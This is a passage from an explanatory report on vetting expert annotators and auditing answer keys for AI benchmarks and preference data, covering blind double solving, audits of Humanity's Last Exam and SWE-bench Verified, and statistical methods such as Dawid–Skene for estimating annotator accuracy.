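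Gonzalez and colleagues required each evaluator to give a score, a written justification and a copy of the proof marked to show where the errors were. The professionals who graded work for GDPval also justified their rankings in detail. Graders can still be wrong, but these records let somebody else audit their judgments.

Goldman also suggested that an outsider could watch experts argue and see who leaves objections unanswered. Developers can do a version of this in writing. One applicant explains her grade, a second objects without knowing who she is, and the first replies. Written exchanges don't reward applicants for speaking confidently or responding quickly, though they still favor good writers. Applicants working at home over several days can also use chatbots to write fluent replies, so such an exchange shows less about them than it once did.

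### Keeping the researchers' interests out

Conflict-of-interest checks usually concern the annotator, who might be grading answers from several developers' models while working for one of those developers. The simplest protection is to conceal where each answer came from, as OpenAI did in GDPval, but concealment is hard to maintain. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from files, then noticed that the contents could still reveal which model had written them. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

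The researchers have interests too, and they usually decide which annotators to drop. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues guarded against this in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (September 2026). They work at Cohere, an AI company, and had invented a new way to score rerankers, which are programs that put search results in order. To test it, they had 46 outside contractors grade how well documents answered search queries. In 185 cases, only one of the two scoring methods, new or standard, agreed with the contractors about which reranker was better. The new method agreed in 72.4% of these cases, compared with about 53% expected by chance.

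The new method won 134 of the 185 cases. A researcher who could see the results while deciding whose grades to keep could easily increase that share. Discarding just ten of the 51 losses would have raised it to about 77%, and the reason for discarding each one might have sounded plausible by itself.

Schmidt and colleagues had a separate team, behind an information barrier, handle recruitment, quality control and all contact with the graders. The team could exclude a grader only for reasons unrelated to either scoring method, such as failing attention checks or agreeing too little with other graders. Some batches, for instance, contained an off-topic document, and any grade above zero for it cancelled that grader's review of the batch. Both scoring methods already treated the document as irrelevant, so cancelling the review could not favour either. The team excluded one person, and restoring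 that person's 14 reviews changed the result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

Most developers could copy this procedure, since it needs no knowledge of the subject. But they should be wary of excluding people for low agreement, because that can remove the best judge, as a researcher's answer key can. The risk is modest when graders with a degree in the subject decide whether a document answers a query, but serious when specialists grade a proof with a subtle gap.

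### Interviews run by AI

Companies that supply expert annotators often use AI to conduct the first interview. The Turkish news site bianet describes video interviews run by AI avatars with names like Zara and Maya. The avatars reportedly assess the technical depth of an applicant's answers, as well as their filler words and words per minute. bianet also says the avatars are designed to measure how logically a person thinks from cadence, enunciation and pacing alone. It gives no source for this, and the companies may pay less attention to speech than bianet suggests.

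If they do score speech, they are measuring something remote from the job, which is reading answers and writing judgements. A hesitant speaker, or someone interviewed in her third language, may be excellent at finding the flaw in a proof. Levy's warning about smooth talkers applies to machines that judge fluency as much as to people who do.

A large experiment does support using AI to conduct interviews, though for a very different job. It covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines, handled by the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). Applicants were randomly assigned to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. Jabarian and Henkel, who ran the experiment, report in *Voice AI in Firms* (2026) that applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive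 a job offer. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, *AI-led job interviews* (2025), job starts rose by 18% and 30-day retention by 17%, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. They think the AI helped because it interviewed applicants more consistently than a large group of human recruiters did, while still responding to each applicant. Its interviews also collected more information relevant to hiring.

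But in every group, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and used them, along with a standardised test, to decide whom to hire. The experiment therefore shows that AI can ask the questions at least as well as recruiters do, but it didn't test whether AI can judge the answers, which is the harder part when the applicant is a mathematician.

*Better Together* (2025) comes closer, because it examines an AI's ratings of candidates' skills after structured interviews of 30 to 40 minutes. It measures the chance that a prediction ranks a candidate who succeeds above one who fails, where guessing would score 50%. Adding the AI's ratings to the information in a CV raised this chance by 18 percentage points for junior candidates, but by only about 8 points for everyone else. The study suggests that a senior candidate's CV may already contain much of what such an interview can reveal. Expert annotators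 tend to have long CVs, so the gain from interviewing them would probably be closer to the smaller figure.

Success in this study meant passing a later interview. The AI screen raised the first-round pass rate from 34% to 54%, which saved recruiters a lot of time. But someone who talks well about her work may do well in both interviews and still grade carelessly. Neither study measured whether interview scores predict how accurately people judge difficult answers.

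A data company could test whether its interview predicts the quality of people's work by admitting a random selection of applicants who scored badly along with those who scored well. It would give everyone work containing the same planted errors, without telling anyone which group each person was in. The company needs the low scorers because, if it hired only the top few percent, their scores would be so similar that even a good interview would seem to predict little. With 100 people in each group and 20 planted errors per person, the company would usually detect a difference between the groups of about six percentage points in the share of errors found, assuming that people's true rates typically differ from the average by about ten points.

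Companies advertise how many applicants they reject. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2%, according to bianet. But selecting so few people raises the quality of recruits only if the test score tracks the quality of their work; choosing 1% by lottery would not raise it on average. Statisticians express how closely the two track each other as a correlation between 0 and 1. If both follow a bell curve, accepting the top scorers gives recruits whose average quality is *r* × *i* standard deviations above the average applicant's, where *r* is the correlation and *i* is the recruits' average test score, measured in standard deviations above the applicants' average.

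| Correlation of test with work | Share accepted | *i* | Average recruit is better than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.67 | 50% of applicants |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2.67 | 61% of applicants |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.75 | 81% of applicants |

A decent test that accepts one applicant in ten is therefore better than a poor one that accepts one in a hundred. The companies would need to publish *r*, which can't be inferred from the acceptance rate.

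Applicants with doctorates or experience of AI work describe on Reddit how they failed to get a contract, and claim that there is "no rhyme or reason" to who gets hired, bianet reports. These complaints show that the process is opaque to applicants, but they are weak evidence that it chooses badly. People turned down by an excellent test would also be puzzled, and those who were accepted have less reason to post.

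### When the right person still does the wrong work

A background check can establish that a cardiologist exists and holds a licence, but not that she is the person at the keyboard three weeks later. She might pass the interview and then hand the account to a relative, or paste every question into a chatbot. Matching her face at each login would catch the relative, unless the cardiologist logs in herself and then leaves, but it wouldn't detect the chatbot.

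An unannounced call is harder to cheat on. The caller asks the cardiologist to explain a grade she submitted the previous week and why she didn't choose the other answer. A second cardiologist can listen in and judge whether the first understands the case. She may honestly have forgotten the item, so the developer should show it to her again before the questions begin.

Recorded interviews and face scans help a company confirm who an expert is, but they could also help somebody impersonate her if they leak. According to bianet, Mercor faced several class-action lawsuits in April 2026 after a security breach at a third party exposed recorded interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers.

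Even a genuine expert in the right subfield may be a poor grader, like the experienced programmers who missed the bugs OpenAI had planted. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi questions whether an expert's judgement should count as evidence, because experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices. That goes too far for questions on which experts have a good record, but it is a good reason not to assume that someone who knows a subject will judge other people's work in it well.

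Graders need patience with approaches they would not have chosen themselves. Gonzalez and colleagues told their evaluators to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it took a different route from the reference solution. A brilliant specialist with strong opinions about the proper way to prove a theorem may find that instruction harder to follow than a less talented colleague would.

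GDPval shows that a strong CV is weak evidence that an expert will grade reliably. For its 220 public tasks, OpenAI recruited additional professionals from each occupation to compare finished work by people and AI models. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement, where coin tosses would give 50%. When other experts re-examined cases where OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings. Some of the disagreement is a matter of taste, since the graders also considered style and layout, but a developer relying on any one of them would be taking a considerable risk.

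GDPval promoted people for writing good tasks, a skill only loosely related to judging finished work. A paid trial of the job would be more informative. The developer could prepare four answers to each of many questions: a correct one that reads well, a correct one that reads badly, and two wrong ones that differ in the same way. It would give each candidate one answer per question and see whether her grades followed correctness or polish. The developer can judge polish without help, but it needs an expert to certify which answers are correct.

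## Having experts write the answer key, and how often such keys are wrong

An expert can certify a wrong answer, and a researcher who can't solve the problem won't notice. To catch such errors, researchers usually have other experts do the same work and compare the results. How well this works depends mostly on whether those experts solve the problem themselves or only read the first expert's solution.

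### Blind double solving and adjudication

The full procedure has five steps:

1. One expert answers the item and writes out her reasoning.
2. A second expert answers it without seeing her work.
3. If their answers differ, the two compare their reasoning.
4. If they still disagree, a third expert rules on the item.
5. If the third expert can't defend any answer, the developer sets the item aside.

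Writing out the reasoning catches some errors at once, because people notice gaps when they have to justify every line.

Blind double solving catches slips, because two experts are unlikely to drop the same minus sign. It can also expose questions with more than one reading. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. One problem asked for the lowest energy of a well-known model of interacting spins without saying which of two conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Someone reading the author's solution could follow it to the end without noticing the choice. Two physicists working separately might well choose different conventions, and they would find the ambiguity when their answers disagreed.

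People who read a finished piece of work catch surprisingly few of its errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) collects trials in which researchers sent journal reviewers manuscripts that contained known errors. In one, 221 reviewers found an average of two out of eight weaknesses. In another, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. Short training courses helped only modestly. These are poor results for people whose task was to look for faults, though a reader would probably catch more in a half-page exam answer, which is much shorter than a manuscript.

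When two experts disagree because one of them made a slip, discussion settles it, since that expert can usually see the mistake once somebody points to the line. But discussion can also let the more senior or more stubborn expert win. The developer should therefore keep both original answers and ask the expert who changes her answer which step convinced her. The third expert should solve the item before reading either argument, because otherwise she will tend to choose between the two answers, and both may be wrong.

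None of these steps catches an error that both experts share. Suppose each expert is right on 90% of comparisons between two answers. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of the comparisons and are both wrong on 1%, so about one in 80 of the agreed answers is wrong. Now suppose that half of each expert's errors come from a false belief they both hold, perhaps from the same outdated guideline. Nearly 6% of the agreed answers are wrong, and no third expert reviews them because the first two agreed. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing a second expert who trained elsewhere and by checking some of the agreed answers against sources.

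Setting aside items that experts disagree on keeps doubtful answers out of the key, but it also removes many of the hardest items. An annotator who does well on the remaining items has shown that she can judge questions on which experts agree.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best evidence on expert-written keys comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), in which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced a test of the same name for AI models. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote its 2,500 public questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

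The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the selection process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one model failed it. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the subject then gave each question one to three reviews, and the organisers and reviewers approved the final set in a second round.

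Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam mainly checked that a question was precise, had a single answer and followed the guidelines. The organisers did not expect them to verify the full accuracy of each solution. Experts spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. So for most questions, nobody tried to solve the problem without seeing the author's answer. Before the release, the organisers recruited students from top American universities to fully solve two samples of 200 questions. They used the first sample to find common kinds of bad question, removed or revised similar ones, and then drew the second. They finally estimated that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of questions.

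In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published a much worse estimate, that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that FutureHouse examined 321 questions with its search agent and outside specialists. The literature supported about half of the answers, and for about 20% the verdict depended on interpretation.

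One disputed question was how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour. FutureHouse's reviewers and an independent expert concluded from the American pharmacy standard that the one-hour limit applies only to vials, and that staff should use an ampoule immediately. The reviewers suspected that the question's author had relied on a set of slides that also misleads AI research tools. A second expert who found the same slides could have repeated the mistake without seeing the author's work.

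The organisers responded with their own review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. Their estimate for the whole exam remained 15.4%.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions for Alibaba. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. Alibaba's experts then made the final decision. They confirmed 668 questions without changes. When a question looked repairable, two independent teams each proposed a correction, and Alibaba's experts chose one or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. The other 689 remained uncertain because settling them would have taken unusual assumptions, authoritative sources or specialists the team didn't have.

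### Why the estimates differ

| Audit | Questions covered | What counted against a question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, before release | samples of 200, all subjects | solvers disagreed with the key, after consulting the author | 15.4% |
| FutureHouse, 2025 | text-only chemistry and biology | published evidence conflicted with the answer | 29% |
| Organisers, after FutureHouse | a biology, chemistry and health subset | several reviewers disagreed, after the author could reply | about 18% |
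| Zhai and colleagues, 2026 | all 2,500 | a fault in the question, answer or worked solution | 46% repaired, 28% uncertain |

Much of the gap between 29% and 18% comes from how objections are counted. The organisers report that their figure rises from 18% to 25% if a single reviewer's objection is enough to count against a question. That accounts for seven of the eleven points, although the two audits didn't cover exactly the same questions. Both sides also had a stake in the result, since the organisers were defending their exam and FutureHouse was demonstrating its search agent.

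Many of the 1,143 repairs by Zhai and colleagues fixed only the worked solution, which has no effect on a model's score, or corrected garbled notation, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. The team still found many wrong answers. Among the questions it could not confirm at first, it judged 36.8% of the answers in mathematics and 38.2% in biology and medicine to be invalid. In engineering and the humanities, it usually judged them "uncertain".

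Models scored much higher after the repairs. On text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. These gains may overstate how good the corrections are, because models helped flag suspicious answers and propose replacements. Models' scores also rise when an expert wrongly accepts a model's answer as the correction.

Auditors make mistakes too. The organisers describe cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. Some contributors based questions on their own laboratory experience, which a reviewer can't look up. Some reviewers of multiple-choice questions searched for proof of an answer when they were supposed to pick the most plausible option. FutureHouse objected to a question whose official answer was that adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, had been recorded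 feeding on nectar. Its reviewers found no such record and may well be right, but one obscure observation would make the official answer correct.

Zhai and colleagues changed another answer that its author could still defend. In one technique for speeding up language models, one model drafts the next few words and another accepts or rejects them. The question was what share of the drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The author answered slightly less than all, because the hardware does the arithmetic a little differently in the two roles. The auditors changed this to all, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who had measured the rate on a real machine might prefer the original answer.

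Ansari and colleagues had faculty members and graduate researchers at Yale and elsewhere audit six sets of physics questions, matching each question to an auditor with expertise in its subfield. Even so, they acknowledge that repairing a faulty question takes expert judgement. Replacing the question writer's answer with a single auditor's therefore carries much the same kind of risk as relying on the writer's answer.

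### How filtering for hard questions collects wrong keys

Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that models failed. The grader marks a model as failing when its answer is wrong, but also when its answer is right and the key is wrong. As models improve, they give fewer wrong answers, but the failures caused by wrong keys remain.

Let *e* be the share of all questions with a wrong key, and *a* the model's accuracy on questions whose key is correct. Assume that the model never gives the same wrong answer as a wrong key, so it fails every such question. Bayes' rule divides the failures caused by wrong keys by all the failures:

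P(wrong key, given that the model fails) = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

If 5% of keys are wrong, then 50 of every 1,000 questions have a wrong key and 950 have a correct one.

| Model's accuracy where the key is correct | Failures with a correct key | Failures with a wrong key | Share of kept questions with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
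| 99% | about 10 | 50 | 84% |

The experts who wrote these keys were equally careful in every row. Only the filter changed.

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could have had a fairly low error rate and still produced a key that was wrong about one time in six. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts (19%) passed the screening against models. If 3% of the attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, about 16% of the questions that passed would have wrong keys, which is close to the organisers' own estimate for the finished exam. This is only an illustration, since contributors may have tried reworded versions of the same question and later reviews removed some bad ones.

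Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by what they show. Two teams had relabelled its 50,000 validation images by hand, so Guo could count the wrong labels that any filter let through. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of the images, according to the newer relabelling. The share was 28% among the images that one fairly old classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in a group got wrong.

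The formula assumes that classifiers never match a wrong label, which was far from true here. Under that assumption, every wrongly labelled image would have survived all 66 classifiers, but only about a fifth did. The classifiers had learned from ImageNet's labels and could often reproduce their mistakes. Even so, a wrongly labelled image was roughly twelve times as likely to survive as a correctly labelled one.

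Keeping only the items a model gets wrong doesn't always leave a bad answer key. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a classifier got wrong, yet its estimated share of wrong labels, based on one annotator's blind labels, was 10%, no higher than in ImageNet itself. After the filter was applied, people picked out clear images of single objects, which probably removed many of the errors. For hard questions in physics or medicine, experts would have to do that later check by solving the questions.

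Ansari and colleagues found an even higher concentration of faults in the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They audited 98 questions where every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. The question or its official answer was at fault in 86 of these cases (88%), the automatic grader in four, and the model in eight. At least 43% of the full set of 202 questions was therefore faulty, and probably somewhat more, since nobody audited the questions the model had passed. The faults included ambiguous wording and missing assumptions as well as wrong answers.

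### SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

In programming benchmarks, the key is usually a set of automatic checks. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a reported bug from a real open-source project and checks whether the model's fix works. OpenAI knew that some of the checks were unfair, so in 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

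OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, covering the 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests checked for details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

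These faults affect at least 16% of all 500 problems. OpenAI didn't audit 362 of them. It selected problems that models had failed, which suggests that faults are rarer in the rest, but some models can pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and OpenAI found evidence that the models it tested had seen some of the problems and official repairs in training. A model that has seen a wrong key can match it, so an audit of only the problems that models fail misses that fault.

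Three engineers had approved each of these problems in 2024. An overly strict test may be easier to spot once a working program has failed it. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after finding that about 30% of the new set's tasks were flawed too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

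FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. This is a share of the whole set, so the closer comparison is with the 16%, which is a minimum, and not with OpenAI's 59.4%, which covers only problems that a model often failed. The 42% also doesn't show how many final answers were wrong, since a problem can need correcting because of its wording.

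### From answer keys to preference labels

Preference labels come from the same kinds of people as answer keys and are open to the same slips, misreadings and false beliefs. Developers also ask experts for problems that make a model fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did. If they pay only for those problems, they also collect wrong keys, because a model's correct answer counts as a failure when the key is wrong.

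The selection effect is weaker for comparisons between two answers, because a model that errs on a wrongly labelled pair will agree with the label. Suppose a developer keeps only the pairs on which its reward model disagrees with the annotator. The share of wrong labels among them is

e × a / (e × a + (1 − e)(1 − a))

If 5% of labels are wrong and the reward model is right half the time, 5% of the labels it disagrees with are wrong. That share rises to 32% if the reward model is right 90% of the time, and to 69% if 20% of all labels are also wrong. A developer could reasonably send the pairs where the model and the label disagree to another expert for a blind judgement, but training on them as especially informative examples would be a mistake.

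Random labeling errors matter less in a large training set than in a benchmark. If 10% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, even a perfect model scores about 90%, however many questions the benchmark has. If annotators choose the worse answer in a random 10% of comparisons, a reward model with enough data can still learn which answer is better, because they choose the better one nine times out of ten. But if most cardiologists on a project learned the same outdated guideline, collecting more of their labels will reinforce that guideline in the reward model.

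Blind judging also protects less when experts are comparing two answers. Two experts who can't see each other's verdicts still read the same answers, and the same fluent but false proof can persuade both. An expert who writes a benchmark's key works out the answer without first reading a proposed one. To get the same protection for a preference label, the developer would have to ask each expert to solve the problem before showing her the model's answers, which takes longer and is impractical for open-ended requests.

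The cost is manageable for an answer key used in screening. Suppose two experts each spend an hour on every one of 100 items and disagree on 30. They then discuss each disagreement for half an hour, and a third expert spends an hour on it. The work takes 260 hours in total, or about $29,000 at the $111 an hour that Mercor claims to pay on average. Doing the same for the 33,000 prompts OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model would cost about $9.5 million. The largest developers could pay that, but they might struggle to find enough of the right specialists for 86,000 hours of work.

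Outsiders found many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because its questions and answers were public. The organisers also invited the public to report errors after the release. Developers rarely publish the preference labels they buy from experts, so outsiders usually can't check them against the literature unless the developer grants access.

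## Estimating accuracy from agreement and repeated judgements

A developer that can't afford two experts for every item can still have two experts label the same sample of items and count how often they agree. Under certain assumptions about how experts err, the developer can use that count to estimate how often the experts' labels are wrong, even without knowing the correct answer to any item.

### Two judges and one equation

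In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) made this estimate for 5,062 proofs that six AI models wrote for 1,010 mathematics competition problems. Thirteen judges graded the proofs over four weeks. All had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, gave a short reason, and could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found the proof too convoluted.

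In the team's pilot, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs, and around 35% of the proofs went to two judges. The team then used the judges' feedback to clear up ambiguities in the instructions. Over the whole project, about 10% of the proofs went to two judges, and the two agreed on 90.4% of those.

To get from agreement to accuracy, suppose that every judge errs on the same share of proofs, *p*, and that the errors are independent. Two judges then agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², or when both are wrong, which has probability p²:

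0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

Solving for *p* gives (1 − √(2 × 0.904 − 1)) / 2, or about 5%. The equation has a second solution, about 95%, because two judges who were almost always wrong would agree just as often. That is implausible for olympiad mathematicians, but the agreement rate alone doesn't rule it out.

The sample was also fairly small, at about 500 pairs of grades. Chance could easily move the agreement rate by 2.6 points either way, so the true rate probably lies between 87.8% and 93.0%. By the equation, those rates correspond to error rates of 6.5% and 3.6%.

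The estimated error rate of 5% is close to the lowest that 90.4% agreement allows. If a proof is either correct or incorrect and two judges disagree about it, exactly one of them is wrong. The judges disagreed on 9.6% of the proofs in the sample, so at least 4.8% of their grades were wrong, whatever we assume about the judges. Assuming that their errors are independent adds only about a quarter of a percentage point, for proofs that both judges graded wrongly.

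An overall error rate of 5% can also mean a higher error rate among the proofs marked correct. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Suppose the judges make only this mistake and never reject a sound proof. They marked 43% of the proofs correct and 57% incorrect. In half of the disagreements, or 4.8% of all proofs, a given judge rejects the proof and the other passes it. The other judge therefore passes 4.8 of every 57 flawed proofs, or 8.4%. At that rate, about 5% of all proofs are flawed but marked correct by a given judge, and they make up 12% of the proofs that judge marks correct. The 12% is the more relevant figure for a developer that trains a model on the proofs marked correct.

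The agreement rate is also easy to mistake for the judges' accuracy, which can be higher. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) describes the human judges' 90.4% agreement rate as their estimated accuracy. OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-120B matched 87.67% of the labels on a test set of 292 proofs from the corpus, and Mahdavi and colleagues conclude from the small gap that the labels are too noisy for evaluating strong graders. But judges who err independently on 5% of proofs would agree at about the same rate, and a perfect grader would match 95% of their labels, more than seven points above GPT-OSS-120B. Mahdavi and colleagues may still be right to be cautious, because the test set is small and the judges' errors may not be independent.

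### Three experts of unequal skill

The rate at which two experts agree doesn't show which of them is more accurate. If they agree on 86% of items, both may be right on about 92%, or one may be right on 95% and the other on 90%, or one may be right on all of them and the other on 86%. Researchers can find out which is the case by having a third expert label the same items.

Suppose that each item has two possible answers, that each answer is correct half the time, and that an expert is equally likely to err whichever is correct. Let *c* be twice an expert's accuracy minus one, so that someone who guesses has a *c* of 0 and someone who never errs has a *c* of 1. If their errors are independent, two experts agree at a rate of

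(1 + c₁ × c₂) / 2

Doubling two experts' agreement rate and subtracting one therefore gives the product of their values of *c*. Three experts form three pairs, and the three products are enough to find each expert's *c*.

| Pair | Agreement | Product of their values of *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 86% | 0.72 |
| Ana and Carl | 68% | 0.36 |
| Ben and Carl | 66% | 0.32 |

Multiplying the two products that include Ana and dividing by the one that doesn't gives the square of her *c*, 0.72 × 0.36 / 0.32 = 0.81. Her *c* is therefore 0.9, and her accuracy is 95%. The same steps give Ben a *c* of 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%, and Carl a *c* of 0.4 and an accuracy of 70%, so the developer has measured all three experts' accuracy without answering any of the questions.

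The calculation needs a lot of data, however. On 100 shared items, chance could easily lower the measured agreement between Ben and Carl from 66% to 61%. Ana's estimated accuracy would then be 104%. On 1,000 items, an equally likely drop in agreement would put her estimate at about 97%.

A developer shouldn't dismiss an annotator because of such an estimate without knowing how uncertain it is. In *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014) devised ways to calculate confidence intervals for online workers' error rates, and used them to decide which workers to remove. But online workers label items in bulk, while a specialist who spends 45 minutes on each proof would need 750 hours to label 1,000.

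### The Dawid–Skene method

On a real project, dozens of experts each label different items with only some overlap, and their errors are rarely symmetric. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for this kind of problem in 1979. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) calls it one of the earliest of its type, and still popular and competitive with newer ones. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to combine labels of how bored, confused or engaged people looked in short videos, sets it out in four steps. Applied to experts, they are:

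1. Take the answer that most experts gave to each item as its provisional answer.
2. Compare each expert's labels with the provisional answers to estimate how often the expert errs.
3. Work out the most likely answer to each item again, giving more weight to experts who err less.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The weights in step 3 come from Bayes' rule. Suppose Ana chooses answer A, while Ben and Carl choose B. Ana is right 95% of the time, so her vote multiplies the odds in favour of A by 95/5, or 19. Ben is right 90% of the time and Carl 70%, so their votes multiply the odds in favour of B by 90/10 and 70/30, for a combined factor of 21. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, B now has a probability of 21/40, or 52.5%. A simple vote would have settled the item two to one for B, but the answers are almost equally likely, so the item should go to another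 expert.

The original method keeps these probabilities from one round to the next, while *Fast Dawid-Skene* reaches a result sooner by choosing the most likely answer in every round.

The method also estimates which mistakes each expert makes. For each correct answer, it estimates how often the expert gives each possible label, so it can distinguish a judge who passes flawed proofs from one who rejects sound ones. *BayesPath* (2026) adapted the method to an AI model that identifies tissue from microscope slides, with the model labelling each slide several times from different views. Without the correct labels, the method recovered the model's main confusions, such as reading heart as muscle. A developer could similarly tell a physician that she tends to underrate one type of answer, which is more useful to her than a single accuracy score.

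### What happens when experts share an error

These methods all assume that experts' errors are independent given the correct answer, which fails when experts have learned the same false belief. *ExeCRE* (2026) states this assumption explicitly when it uses the Dawid–Skene method to estimate the reliability of AI-written programs.

Suppose all the experts on a project are wrong together on 10% of items, and each errs independently on 5% of the rest. Any two of them agree on all of the shared errors and on 90.5% of the other items, or 91.5% overall. The two-judge equation then gives an error rate of 4.5%, but each expert is actually wrong on 10% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5% of items. The three-expert formula also underestimates the error rate, because every pair agrees on 91.5% of items, so all three appear to be about 95.5% accurate.

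Unanimous answers can even become less reliable as the developer adds experts. In this example, about 11% of the answers that two experts agree on are wrong, compared with about 16% for ten experts. This happens because each additional expert occasionally slips on a question the others answered correctly, which removes a correct answer from the unanimous set, while the shared errors all remain in it.

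The Dawid–Skene method can even penalise the one expert who is right. Suppose four of five physicians follow an outdated guideline that decides 10% of the cases. The fifth knows the new guideline, and nobody makes any other mistakes. Her colleagues outvote her four to one on those cases, so the method estimates an error rate of 0% for them and 10% for her. A researcher's faulty answer key penalises a better judge in the same way, but here the wrong answers come from her peers.

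More rounds of calculation won't correct the estimate of her accuracy, because the four physicians' view fits the labels perfectly. In less extreme cases, the result also depends on the starting point. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) notes that Dawid and Skene's procedure finds a local maximum, meaning that no small change to the estimates would fit the labels better, though a very different set might. A procedure that starts from the majority's answers will tend to stay near them.

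The judges of the Open Proof Corpus worked from the same guidelines, saw the official solution where there was one, and could talk to one another in a shared channel. After the first several hundred proofs, they also saw a model-written summary of possible flaws. Some of this probably made them more accurate, but it could also have led them to make the same mistakes. If they were all wrong on the same 5% of proofs and erred independently on about 5.3% of the rest, they would also have agreed 90.4% of the time, and 10% of their grades would have been wrong. The range of 3.6% to 6.5% doesn't cover this possibility because it accounts only for sampling error.

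### Experts with different training

Choosing a second expert who trained elsewhere makes shared errors less likely and improves the estimate. For example, two medical schools might each teach a false belief that makes their students wrong on 10% of cases. The two beliefs are unrelated, so they affect the same case only by chance. As before, each physician also errs independently on 5% of the remaining cases.

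| Pair | Agreement | Error rate from the equation | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same school | 91.5% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| Different schools | 75.2% | 14.5% | 14.5% |

The mixed pairs give the right answer because their errors are independent. A developer who knows no medicine can also use the gap between the two agreement rates as a warning. If colleagues from the same school agree much more often than physicians from different schools, at least one school is probably teaching something that the other isn't. The gap doesn't show which school is wrong, and some questions may have no settled answer.

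A developer that sees only the agreement rates and wants them to be high may hire more people like those already on the team, because pairs of experts from the same school look far more reliable. Paying experts for agreement would make this problem worse.

Mixing annotators from different schools can't reveal a false belief that the whole profession holds. It also works less well when they all consult the same website or chatbot.

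### Checking the answers that experts agree on

Finding errors that all the annotators share requires checking agreed answers against evidence from outside the group, which many quality-control procedures never do. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) sets out a careful design for grading 600 model-written answers. One qualified annotator labels all of them. A second, who doesn't see the first one's labels, labels 180 answers with the same mix of subjects as the whole set. A third then rules on every disagreement, every answer that either annotator found impossible to judge, and every label given with low confidence.

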